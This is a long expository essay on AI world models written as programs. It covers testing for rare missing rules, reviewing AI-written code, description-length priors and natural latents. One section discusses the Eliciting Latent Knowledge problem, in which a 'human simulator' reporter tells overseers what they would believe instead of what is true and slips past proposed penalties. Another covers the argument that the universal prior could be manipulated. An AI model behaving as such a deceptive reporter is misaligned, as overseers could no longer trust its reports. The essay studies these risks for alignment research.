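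There is little reason to keep the network when the program predicts real outcomes at least as well, including rare and serious ones. The adder and the law of gravity meet this condition, but in both cases a short exact rule exists. When the network is clearly better, the program translated from it is useful for finding mistakes and suggesting tests, but it is weak evidence that the network is safe in unusual situations.

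The engineer could also run both the network and the program, and have the car slow down whenever they disagree. This would catch the ice and the low sun, but the car would slow down in 1% of situations. It also requires a safe fallback, which a car usually has but an aircraft on final approach may not. Mistakes that the network and the program share would still be missed, and there are likely to be some because the engineer fitted the program to the network's answers.

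The engineer can use the disagreements to repair the program. If she notices that the temperature was below zero in all 100 icy cases, she can fix the program with one more line. This is counterexample-guided repair, where the counterexamples are cases in which the program's output differs from the network's. It works well when the disagreements have a cause that people can name. If they come from thousands of small corrections, each new line removes little of the disagreement, and the program becomes too long to read before it becomes accurate.

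### Readable neurons

The ice detector would be easier to find if people could tell what each part of a network responds to. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the units of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to split the model's activity into cleaner units. They used this finding to build a method for tracing computations through the neurons themselves. The finding challenges the view, standard for years, that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which was why researchers trained sparse autoencoders.

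This is some reason for hope, because a shorter list of neurons is easier to inspect, and inspection could help with the cases that measuring fidelity misses. If the car's network has a neuron for freezing temperatures, an inspector could find it before anyone drives on ice and ask why the program has no such variable.

But a list of neurons is more like a list of variable names than a program, because it doesn't include the rules that connect them. In a rare case, a neuron's main function may also not be the one that matters. Even a short list may include neurons that aren't readable. If a prediction depends on 20 neurons, and each independently has, say, a 90% chance of being understandable, the chance that all 20 are understandable is only about 12%. Transformers also contain attention, which moves information between positions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam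 of the interpretability company Goodfire describes the layers that contain neurons as already fairly tractable, but expects researchers to need different tools for attention.

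## Checking the program by testing and by reading

The usual way to check whether a program is good enough for a planner to use is to compare its predictions with recorded transitions. Lehrach and colleagues, for example, turn each recorded transition into a small test that the program has to pass. These tests run automatically, take little computation and don't require a full description of the true rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't have. But Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, points out that a program can match every past observation and still be wrong in situations the agent hasn't seen.

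### A program that passed the test and lost games

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much harm such an error can do. The study used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the other side's general. Aguilar Martín added one rule: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game would be a draw.

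The rule decides only about 2.5% of games between players who move at random, because most of those games end early. Competent players avoid early blunders, so 43% of their games reach the move limit, compared with about 5% of random games.

The language model GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs, each from a sample of about 40 random games and a rulebook that left out the extra rule. Nine programs passed by reproducing every transition in their sample. The missing rule had not decided any game in those nine samples. All ten programs whose samples included a game decided by the rule failed.

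To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín also wrote a program by hand that was correct in every other respect. A planner used each program to play against the same planner with the true rules. The scores count a draw as half a win:

| Program the planner used | Score |
|---|---|
| True rules | 49.5% |
| Hand-written, without the extra rule | 40.4% |
| Model-written from the incomplete rulebook, passed the test | 34.5% |
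| Model-written from the complete rulebook | 47.1% |

The missing rule alone caused a drop of 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). The model-written programs did worse, probably because they had other flaws.

Average accuracy on the states the planner visited wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The program without the rule was right on over 98% of them. It was wrong only when the game reached the move limit with unequal pieces. Those states made up less than 1% of the ones visited, but they determined who won. A tester therefore has to look at the individual failures, even if there are few.

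### How likely a test is to miss a rule

Call the probability that one random game triggers the rule its rarity. A single game misses the rule with probability 1 − rarity, so *N* independent games all miss it with probability (1 − rarity)^*N*. If they all miss it, a program without the rule passes. If even one game triggers the rule, the program fails the test and nobody uses it. The expected loss from using whatever passes is therefore

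danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^*N*

where the play cost is how much the planner's average score falls when the program lacks the rule, here 0.091. With a rarity of 2.5%, 40 games miss the rule with probability 0.975⁴⁰, or 36%, and the danger is about 0.033. With 100 games, the probability falls to 8% and the danger to about 0.007. The result depends heavily on the rarity:

| Rarity | Chance that 40 games miss the rule | Danger | Chance that 100 games miss the rule | Danger |
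|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.001 | 0.003% | 0.000 |
| 2.5% | 36% | 0.033 | 8% | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.087 | 90% | 0.082 |

The danger is an average over many attempts to build a program. In any one attempt, the flawed program either fails the test or passes and causes the full loss of 0.091.

If a rule comes up in 2.5% of random games, it takes 182 games to bring the chance of missing it below 1%. A rule ten times rarer takes about 1,840. If a world has ten independent rules that each come up in 2.5% of games, 100 games would miss at least one of them 56% of the time.

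The probability of a miss is exact if the games are independent, but the harm to play has to be measured. The harm stayed roughly constant when Aguilar Martín moved the limit, because competent players reached the limit about equally often, while random players reached it much less often when it was later. This may not hold in other games.

This kind of failure also requires a world in which skilled behaviour leads to situations that random behaviour seldom reaches. In Connect Four, every added rule that strongly affected competent play also came up in at least 12% of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly reveal it. Aguilar Martín took a tic-tac-toe program that had passed the test, checked it on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner. The failure is more of a risk for robots, because an arm that moves its joints at random will hardly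 ever pick up a cup.

A planner can even favor actions because the program is wrong about them. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) simulated a cart on a track with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall. Random driving rarely reached the wall. But when the program lacked the wall, the planner drove the cart into it in every episode, because the program predicted a large reward on the other side. The planner lost nearly all the reward it could have earned.

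Testing on a fresh sample helps, mainly because it adds more games. If 40 games are used to write the chess program and another 40 to test it, the chance that both samples miss the rule is 13%. In the second study, 650 programs matched the sample they were written from, but 40 of them did not match a fresh sample of the same size.

### Tests by a competent player

Changing who plays the test games can help far more than adding games. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with Beacon, a two-player game in which each player has a secret type, 0 or 1. For eight rounds, each player chooses between two moves, one that is safe for their type and one that loses the game. The survivors then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the earlier moves.

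Aguilar Martín wrote a program that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, when it gives the opposite answer. Two random players both survive that long in one game out of 65,536. A test on 2,000 random games made 8,156 checks and found no error. Two planners with correct programs always draw, but a planner with this program lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner with a correct one.

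Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the flaw. That game reached the final round, where the test found four errors and rejected the program.

One game was enough because competent players always reach the final round of Beacon. If they triggered a rule in only a quarter of their games, 16 games would reduce the chance of missing it to 1%, still far fewer than the 182 random games above. But the method requires a competent player, and the one in Beacon planned with the true rules, which someone testing a model of an unfamiliar world doesn't have.

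A planner that uses the program under test is an imperfect substitute. It finds mistakes that make an action look better than it is, like the missing wall, but misses those that make an action look worse, like a rule that wrongly treats the refuelling station as single-use, because it avoids those actions. A tester therefore also needs some games or experiments chosen without using the program's predictions.

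The test also has to cover what players can see. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín hid the centre square of tic-tac-toe from both players but left this out of the rulebook. The resulting program got every transition right, so a test of transitions alone would have accepted it, but it was right about what the players saw only 2% of the time.

### Finding the flaw without fixing it

When a test exposes a missing rule, giving the language model examples of the rule in action may not fix the program. It didn't in the chess-like game, where the programs stalled at 95.9% accuracy with 54 real examples and still lacked the rule. Aguilar Martín also let the planner play with the flawed program, labelled its games with the correct results and added them to the examples. The programs then failed the test, as they should, but the language model still didn't write the missing rule.

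In a larger trial, two sizes of GPT-5.4 wrote 120 programs from up to 200 games at a time, and none of the programs contained the rule. The error messages had cut off the correct results, so Aguilar Martín fixed the messages and ran 12 more attempts. All 12 failed, although nine of the programs were right about almost everything else. When the rulebook included the rule, the language model wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

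The incomplete rulebook may have been part of the problem. In one run, Claude Sonnet reviewed the cases that contradicted its program but followed the rulebook rather than the data, writing that calling them draws "already matched the specification".

But this can't be the whole explanation, because language models recovered some rules that their instructions left out. In the Aguilar Martín study with the cart, GPT-5.4 models wrote the exact rule for a wall or a pendulum's stop in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample included contact with it. They failed in all 156 attempts when the obstacle was a region on a flat surface, such as a disc that freezes whatever enters it. A standard circle-fitting calculation found the disc in 12 of 20 samples, so the data often contained enough information. The language model worked out the radius every time it was given the disc's centre, but it never found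 the disc when told only that the region was a circle.

### Why agents that experiment do better

Agents in ARC-AGI-3 start without the rules but recover most of the ones they need. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that completed 179 of the 183 public levels. Like Schema, the agent plans in a Python program and stops when an observation contradicts a prediction. Its harness also blocks further actions until the program reproduces the whole history.

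These agents collect observations in the situations their plans lead to. In the chess-like game, such an agent would play to the move limit, expecting a draw, and find that it had lost. The failed repairs show that this kind of evidence isn't always enough, but the agent could then play to the limit again with more pieces than its opponent, then with fewer, and compare the results. The language models in Aguilar Martín's studies received examples and error messages, but couldn't choose the next game. An agent with a coding workspace can also write and run a calculation, such as the circle fit, instead of guessing the formula.

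The agents also use newer language models, which may matter as much as the experiments. Rodionov compared agents that kept their theory of the game in prose with others that had to write it as a program and check it against the history. The version with exact checks scored highest in all four main comparisons, sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources. But with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version with prose notes also completed every public level. Nobody has given such an agent the chess-like game with its misleading rulebook, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

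Even successful agents end up with programs that are wrong in many places. Skoutnev and colleagues took states that Twin had visited and tried actions it had never taken there. The final programs reproduced 99.4% of the recorded transitions but predicted only 70.1% of the new ones exactly. In one game, the program reproduced 712 of 713 recorded transitions and got 9.9% of the new ones right.

An exact match is a crude measure, because one wrong cell out of 4,096 counts as a failure. In another game, the program got 43% of the new frames wrong, but nearly all the errors were in a progress bar at the edge of the screen. A planner can usually ignore a progress bar, but not who wins at the move limit. Skoutnev and colleagues therefore also tested plans, which comes much closer to measuring what matters for planning. They started a search six moves before the end of 174 levels. Inside the programs,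 the search found 107 routes to the goal, and 82 of them worked in the real game. The same search in the real game found a route on 159 levels.

### Would a reader notice the missing rule?

Testing can miss a rule that no test triggers, so it would be useful if a person could find the gap by reading. In simplified form, the flawed chess program decides the result like this:

```python
def result(state):
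    if state["captured_general"] is not None:
        return opponent_of(state["captured_general"])
    if state["moves"] >= 100:
        return "draw"
    return "game continues"
```

A reader who knows the extra rule will see the mistake at once, but one who has only the recorded games has little reason to question the draw, because many board games end that way. Reading lets people compare a program with what they already know, so it works best for worlds they know well.

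A reader can spot an invented rule more easily than a missing one, because the invented rule appears in the program. In the Aguilar Martín study with the cart and pendulum, four programs modeled a second stop that didn't exist. Three of them passed a test on fresh data, because no recorded run reached the false stop. A reader would have found the extra line and could have asked what evidence supported it.

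### Experiments on reading transparent models

An early series of experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people understand models better when they can see inside them. The 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version.

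People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the formula's large mistakes on unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage almost disappeared.

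The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so engineers with time to investigate might do better. Still, the result shows that predicting what a model will do and noticing that the prediction is wrong are different abilities. Legibility helps with the first, but the second also requires attention to the world.

A newer experiment is closer to the problem of the missing rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people sets of formal rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could obey all the rules.

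Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that they did would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

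Most of the participants had little training in formal logic, and those with more did somewhat better. Python is also easier for most engineers to read than temporal logic. But participants typically went wrong by approving sensible-looking rules that left out a necessary condition, and someone reading the chess program could easily make the same mistake.

### Reviewing code that AI writes

Programmers who review code at work have more training but may have less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By the end, about 90% of proposed code changes were labeled as AI-authored. The number of changes per reviewer had roughly doubled, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated reviewers came to cover more changes than people did.

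The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes, so quality didn't visibly suffer. But these measures include only the faults that somebody noticed, and a world model could lack a rarely needed rule for years before anyone noticed. The study also covered only a single company with ordinary business software, where customers complain when something breaks.

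Scientists who review research papers may not look at the code at all. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One expert said a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code in which the AI reviewer found a serious problem. Another thought an AI reviewer was right that a check was missing, but couldn't be certain without reading all the code. These are individual comments, but the second describes a general difficulty, because a person has to know the whole program to confirm that something is missing from it.

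### Making thousands of lines easier to check

Schema's program for MazeBench had about 2,000 lines, and PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000. At ten seconds a line, reading 4,000 lines takes about 11 hours, and the next repair may change some of them, so reviewers need ways to find the lines most worth reading.

Small modules help when each covers one kind of behaviour, because a repair may then change only a few lines. A person can carefully read a short diff (a display of what changed between two versions). A diff would also draw attention to the odd line in the vault program that keeps the diamond present after a theft, but it can't show a rule that nobody wrote. Small modules can also interact, as PoE-World's do, so reading one isn't enough to know what the model predicts.

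Tying each rule to its tests is more useful for finding gaps. Suppose the draw rule is named `draw_at_move_limit` and comes with a list of the recorded games in which it applied. In 40 random games that never triggered the extra rule, the draw rule would typically have applied about once, with equal pieces on both sides. A reader can see that this is thin evidence and that nobody has tried unequal pieces, which suggests testing them next. The cart's program has no line about a wall, but a chart of the recorded positions would show that no run went past a certain point. Like the note about the odd apartments, the list and the chart direct attention to unusual cases.

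A formal proof can establish that a property holds in every case, even untested ones. A proof tool could establish that no push in the box program takes the box off the grid. It could also prove that every game in the chess program ends by move 100, but the flawed version has this property too. To expose the flaw, someone would have to ask for a proof that unequal pieces never lead to a draw, and a person who thought of that would already suspect the rule. People can also write down the wrong property, and *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that a tool will check whatever the user wrote, even if the user misunderstood it. A proof about the program also doesn't establish that the program matches the world.

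An AI assistant can explain a module, list the rules with the fewest tests and read 4,000 lines without tiring, but its judgements can be wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments that each used five Python functions, with one bug planted in every function. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step early, in every run. For bugs that could be recognised only with knowledge of the subject, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. One function calculated rates with the wrong interpolation method, and in all five runs the AI reviewer criticised something else and judged the function correct. A panel of four models from three families had the same range of results, so a second opinion from another company's model doesn't guarantee that a bug will be found.

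The missing chess rule is a bug of this second type. An assistant with the same incomplete rulebook might well approve the draw, as Claude Sonnet did. Asking the assistant to suggest a test is safer than asking it to approve the program, because a useless test wastes only one game, while a mistaken approval puts the flawed program into use. The assistant might suggest playing to the move limit with one piece more than the opponent, and the result in the real game would show whether the draw is correct.

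## Judging whether the simplest program uses human concepts

A reviewer of the chess program can suggest a game with unequal pieces as a test because the program has variables for pieces and moves. If its variables matched nothing a chess player recognises, the reviewer wouldn't know what to test. Some researchers hope that nobody will have to force world models into human terms. They expect that a search for the shortest program that predicts our observations will find one whose parts represent things such as diamonds and people.

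*Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building a readable model of the world, argues that a good compression stores each fact only once. Thousands of pixels in every frame depend on where the diamond is, so a program that stores its position and works out the pixels is shorter than one that describes each pixel separately. The plan is to compress a large, varied dataset as far as possible and then read the result. People seem to do something similar when they understand a body through its organs or an economy through its firms. But they can't explain how they ride a bicycle, so even people can read only part of their own world models.

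### Shortest in which language?

The description length of a program is the number of bits it takes to write the program in a given language. At 8 bits per character, the five lines of Python for the box take about 1,700 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*:

C(*x*) = min { length of *p* : running *p* outputs *x* }

This number depends on the language, but only to a limited extent. If A and B are general-purpose languages, a programmer can write an interpreter for B in A and put it in front of any B program to get an A program that does the same thing. So C_A(*x*) ≤ C_B(*x*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The invariance theorem therefore states that complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, which is the same for all data.

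The theorem puts no limit on how large the constant can be. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov, who in 1965 doubted that anyone could choose the language non-arbitrarily but guessed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits matters little for the text of *War and Peace*, which takes millions.

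It matters a great deal for choosing between programs, because a prior that favours short programs halves with every extra bit. Suppose two programs make the same predictions, one in terms of diamonds and people and the other in terms of particles:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Program in human concepts | 900 bits | 1,300 bits |
| Particle-level program | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
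| Favoured program | Human concepts | Particles |
| Odds | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 2³⁰⁰ to 1 |

The numbers are invented, but a difference of 400 bits is well within the range Kolmogorov guessed. It changes the odds from about 10³⁰ to 1 for human concepts to about 10⁹⁰ to 1 against them. More data can't decide between the two programs, because both give every observation the same probability.

If the particle-level program predicts slightly better, enough data will settle the choice in its favour. For example, if it reduces surprise by a hundredth of a bit per video frame, the human-concept program's 100-bit lead in language A disappears after 10,000 frames, which is less than seven minutes of video.

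### What the constant leaves safe

For pure prediction, the constant is mostly harmless. The universal prior considers all programs at once, and gives data *x* the probability

M(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all minimal programs *p* whose output starts with *x*

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the main guarantee for the universal prior M, which is that if a computable model takes *k* bits to write down, M gives any data at least 2^(−*k*) times the probability that the model gives. If a good model takes 1,000 bits, M's total surprise is therefore at most 1,000 bits greater than the model's, however long the data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that changing the programming language changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. If that constant is a few hundred, it doesn't matter to a system that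 makes billions of predictions.

No such guarantee covers the contents of the favoured program or the behaviour of an agent that acts on the predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with the universal prior, and found that a bad choice of language can make it behave very badly. If the agent predicts with high confidence that an action will lead to disaster, it never takes that action, so it never collects the observations that would correct a mistaken prediction.

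*The Wrong Razor* (2026) goes further, showing that for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that rules none of them out is within a factor of two of a shortest-is-best prior in some code. The three rules for the refuelling station had priors of 60%, 10% and 30%. A code that gives them 1, 4 and 2 bits produces weights of 1/2, 1/16 and 1/4, all within a factor of two of those priors. So "prefer the shortest" means little until somebody chooses the language. Requiring the language to be natural, in the sense of being easy to translate into some reference language, only moves the choice to the reference language.

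*Research Agenda* specifies a language that people can read, such as Python. If Python suits the world badly, part of the shortest program would define a better language, and the rest would be written in that language. *Research Agenda* assumes that a reader could follow the definitions one simple step at a time. It also argues that a neural network couldn't be the better language, because every weight would add to the program's length.

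That last argument has a gap, because a short program can train a network. A training program of 10,000 characters takes 80,000 bits and doesn't need to list any weights, since it can compute them from the data it has already reproduced. The program would still have to store corrections for whatever the network predicts badly, but it might compress the data very well without containing a readable representation of a diamond.

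### Finding the camera among the particles

A particle-level program also has to say where in its simulated universe the observations come from. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a breakdown by Wei Dai:

length = laws of physics + starting conditions + pointer to the observer

The pointer takes only about 340 bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so picking out one litre takes about 280 bits, and picking out one second in 13.8 billion years takes about 60 more. The program also needs a rule that turns the particles in a camera into pixels, which is a reason for it to contain something like the concept of a camera, but not the concept of a diamond.

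The starting conditions could take far longer to describe than the laws of physics, unless they follow a simple rule too. *Synthesizing standalone world models part 4* argues both for and against the idea that galaxies and other later structure make the early universe easier to describe briefly. For a week of video from one vault, a few rules about diamonds and thieves would surely be shorter than a description of a universe. As the data become more varied, the program needs more rules about separate things, while the laws of physics stay the same length.

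### Predictions from another universe

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worries that intelligent beings inside some programs could manipulate the universal prior's predictions. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output correct predictions until a decision they care about, then a false one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out this argument at length.

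In the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano argues that the makers of such a plan could lose very few bits. A civilisation that pursued it with only 1% probability would lose about 7 bits. A civilisation can also build signals that are easier to read out of a universe than the data from an ordinary camera. The main objection in that discussion is that the inhabitants can't observe which events their universe outputs. In one small example there are 3⁸⁰ possible output rules, and intelligence doesn't help anyone guess which one applies. Christiano replies that they needn't pick one, because they can ignore the rules they can't influence and aim at many of the others at once.

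Wyeth was sceptical of the argument that the universal prior is malign but came to take it more seriously. The prior isn't restricted to observations that reach a decision-maker, so an ordinary physical hypothesis needs extra bits to point to one. Simulators who want influence would choose decision-makers anyway, so their hypothesis needs fewer bits for its pointer. It is unknown whether this saving offsets the bits needed to describe their universe. That universe would also have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

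Nobody can compute the universal prior, so this argument is a weak reason to expect problems in a real search. But it does show that a program can be short and fit every past observation while its variables describe something other than our world.

### A simple reporter may imitate people

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues consider a more practical version of the problem. They ask whether a preference for simplicity would select the honest direct translator over the human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would. The translator seems simpler at first, because it needs only a dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

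But the human simulator has a fixed length, while the dictionary grows as the network's model moves further from ours. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits. The dictionary might take 2 million bits if the network represents solid objects, 5 million if it represents molecules, 8 million for atoms and 11 million for fields. With fields, the honest reporter is longer than the simulator. Asking only about diamonds shortens the dictionary but doesn't limit its growth. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe mismatches, and a human model simpler than the network's, among the conditions that make the problem hardest.

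Christiano and colleagues then tried other penalties, and found a way around each:

| Penalise a reporter that | Why this might favour honesty | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a lot of computing time | The translator can reuse the network's work | The training questions are easy for a model of a person |
| Reads the network's late results | The theft comes before the final video | What people will believe may be clear before the theft |
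| Works with many different networks | A dictionary fits only one network | It can check for the expected network and otherwise answer nonsense |
| Gives inconsistent answers across scenes | Human beliefs change with what is visible | It can learn to look consistent |

In one example of the case of the late results, a robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, a reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. If it answers as soon as either the diamond is safe or people will think so, it saves time but gives the wrong answer if the robber then steals the diamond.

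Outside proposals ran into a similar problem. One rewarded reporters whose answers were hard to predict, assuming that the truth varies more than human beliefs do. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a human simulator could make its answers hard to predict by using the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

Christiano and colleagues considered the penalty on computing time the most promising, because with well-chosen hard questions an honest reporter might need less computing time than a dishonest one. Encrypted messages wouldn't work for this, since neither reporter could read them.

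### Limited computing time favours coarse concepts

No real system can use the particle-level program. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If a simulation does one operation per molecule for every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds of simulated time, simulating the litre for one second takes 2.5 × 10³⁷ operations. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 800 billion years.

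How much this helps depends on the penalty. One common choice adds a bit for every doubling of the running time. In language B, the human-concept program might need a billion steps, which adds 30 bits and brings its total to 1,330. The particle-level program needs 2.5 × 10³⁷ steps even for the litre of air, but this adds only 124 bits, so its total is still lower, at 1,124. A strict limit on running time would exclude the particle-level program. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one participant proposes such a limit and points out that a guarantee like the universal prior's would still hold relative to any predictor that runs within the limit. Another replies that the limit would exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, and that the search might find a better learning algorithm instead of a description of the world.

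A real reasoner can also hold a theory that is slow to compute and use shortcuts to make predictions, as scientists do. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* includes the reply that induction needn't favour fast computations, since theories in physics can take enormously long to run. An AI system could likewise have a theory about particles but predict with shortcuts unfamiliar to people.

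The limit is therefore a good reason to expect coarse variables, but a much weaker reason to expect the ones humans use. The box program runs about equally fast whether it stores (*x*, *y*) or numbers the cells from 0 to 24. The robber example shows that computing what people will believe can be quicker than computing what is true.

### When two models must share a concept

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed, is a reason to expect different minds to use the same coarse variables. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes it as the idea that efficient concepts are largely a feature of the world, so different AI models should converge on similar concepts, and these should make sense to people.

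Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result about part of this. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ that someone uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is close to a natural latent for two distant parts of the gas. Either part is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one part give almost no further information about those in the other.

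Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has hidden variables that satisfy mediation. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's variables, whatever they are, because Bob's variables must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's variable. The converse also holds, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Alice can therefore be sure that her variable is a function of his only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

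The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two majorities nearly always agree, so seeing one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

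For the vault, the natural latent depends on what the two observations are. If they are images from two cameras, it is whether the case seems to contain a diamond, because a good copy looks like a real diamond in both. If half the stones are copies, an image leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the stone is real, so "real diamond" fails the redundancy condition. "Real diamond" comes closer to being a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are the atoms in the two halves of the stone, because either half reveals the material, and the material accounts for much of what the halves have in common. But a network that predicts only video may make no predictions about the atoms, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

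The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the translation. If Bob's variables are the positions of all the particles, they determine whether the stone is a diamond, but the function that works this out could still be very long, which is the same problem that honest reporters had. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to match words to latents, and they offer the convergence of different minds as an intuition. They suggest that a system with limited memory should tend to store natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain how two observations are connected. Natural latents also don't always exist.

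### Libraries and language models

Learned libraries provide some evidence of convergence on human concepts. DreamCoder rediscovered parts of vector algebra and classical physics, although people chose its tasks and starting instructions. The operators in Ahmed and colleagues' second TheoryCoder also resemble the ones people write, but they came from a language model trained on human text.

Language models are the most practical reason to expect readable variables. A language model gives every program a probability, and a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ corresponds to a description length of 900 bits. Searching with a language model therefore amounts to choosing language A, in which human concepts have short descriptions. This works whether or not the world favours those concepts, so its success is not evidence for or against the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also gives the name `diamond_location`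 a short description without ensuring that the variable tracks the diamond.

*Asking without Telling* (2020), an early test, found only a partial match between human categories and the internal states of two language models, ELMo and BERT. It used a probe to sort those states into groups without giving it the human categories. People formed a clear group in ELMo, dates formed one in BERT, and both models separated small numbers from large ones. The method can miss categories that are there, so a missing group is only weak evidence that a model lacks the category. Both models are tiny by current standards and learned from human text.

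### An experiment that could decide it

The evidence so far is of very different kinds:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant | Theorem |
| The constant is only hundreds of bits for reasonable languages | Kolmogorov's guess |
| A natural latent is a function of any rival explanation's variables | Theorem, if both models make the same predictions |
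| Different minds will converge on natural latents | Conjecture, with indirect evidence |
| The shortest program consists of human-like concepts | Conjecture |
| Simple reporters will imitate people | Possible in theory, frequency unknown |
| Other universes influence the universal prior | Conjecture, with no test in sight |
| Language models contain some human categories | Tested, in models trained on human text |

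A direct test can't use the shortest program, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, even to within a constant, as Bauwens and colleagues explain. Researchers could still compare the shortest programs that a strong search finds. They would need a simulated world of particles, some of which clump together into objects, including gems and copies that look the same on camera but respond differently to a probe. The system doing the search would need to have never learned from human text. The researchers would repeat the search in several very different programming languages, with several limits on running time.

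People who hadn't seen the programs would label the objects in their own terms. For each program, the researchers would then use ordinary scenes to look for the shortest dictionary that translates its variables into these labels, and test it on scenes where someone swaps a gem for a copy. If the simplest programs do use human concepts, the dictionaries should be short in every programming language, stay short as the programs predict better, and give correct answers about the swaps. If they are short in only one language, the concepts came from the choice of language. If they work on ordinary scenes but fail after a swap, the programs have learned only what gems look like.

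Success in such a small world would be only modest evidence about the real one, but failure would be strong evidence against the hope that the simplest program uses human concepts, because the small world is so much easier. The orbit-predicting networks of Liu and colleagues already give some reason for caution, because the quantities they stored depended on how many past positions they were given.

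## Comparing programs with neural world models on control tasks

A program made of familiar concepts may still be worse for planning than a neural network. A fair test has to give both the same training data, observations while acting, planner, prior knowledge from people, and definition of success. None of the comparisons below keeps all five the same.

Schwoebel and colleagues compared verified programs with models that had learned from 10,000 transitions in two small symbolic worlds. The programs were exact even far outside the range of the training data, where the learned models got no state exactly right. But the programs came from the worlds' rules and needed no data, so the test measured the value of knowing the rules in advance, not of learning them as code.

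### VisualPatchWorld and LeWM

*VisualPatchWorld* covers four simulated tasks in which the system must learn the dynamics. In Two-room, a dot moves to a target, sometimes through a door. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm reaches for a point. In PushT, a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

The system builds each program in two stages. It first picks a general form for the dynamics by running short experiments in the simulator. For PushT, it has to answer three questions:

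- Does the disc move as if a damped spring pulled it towards the commanded position?
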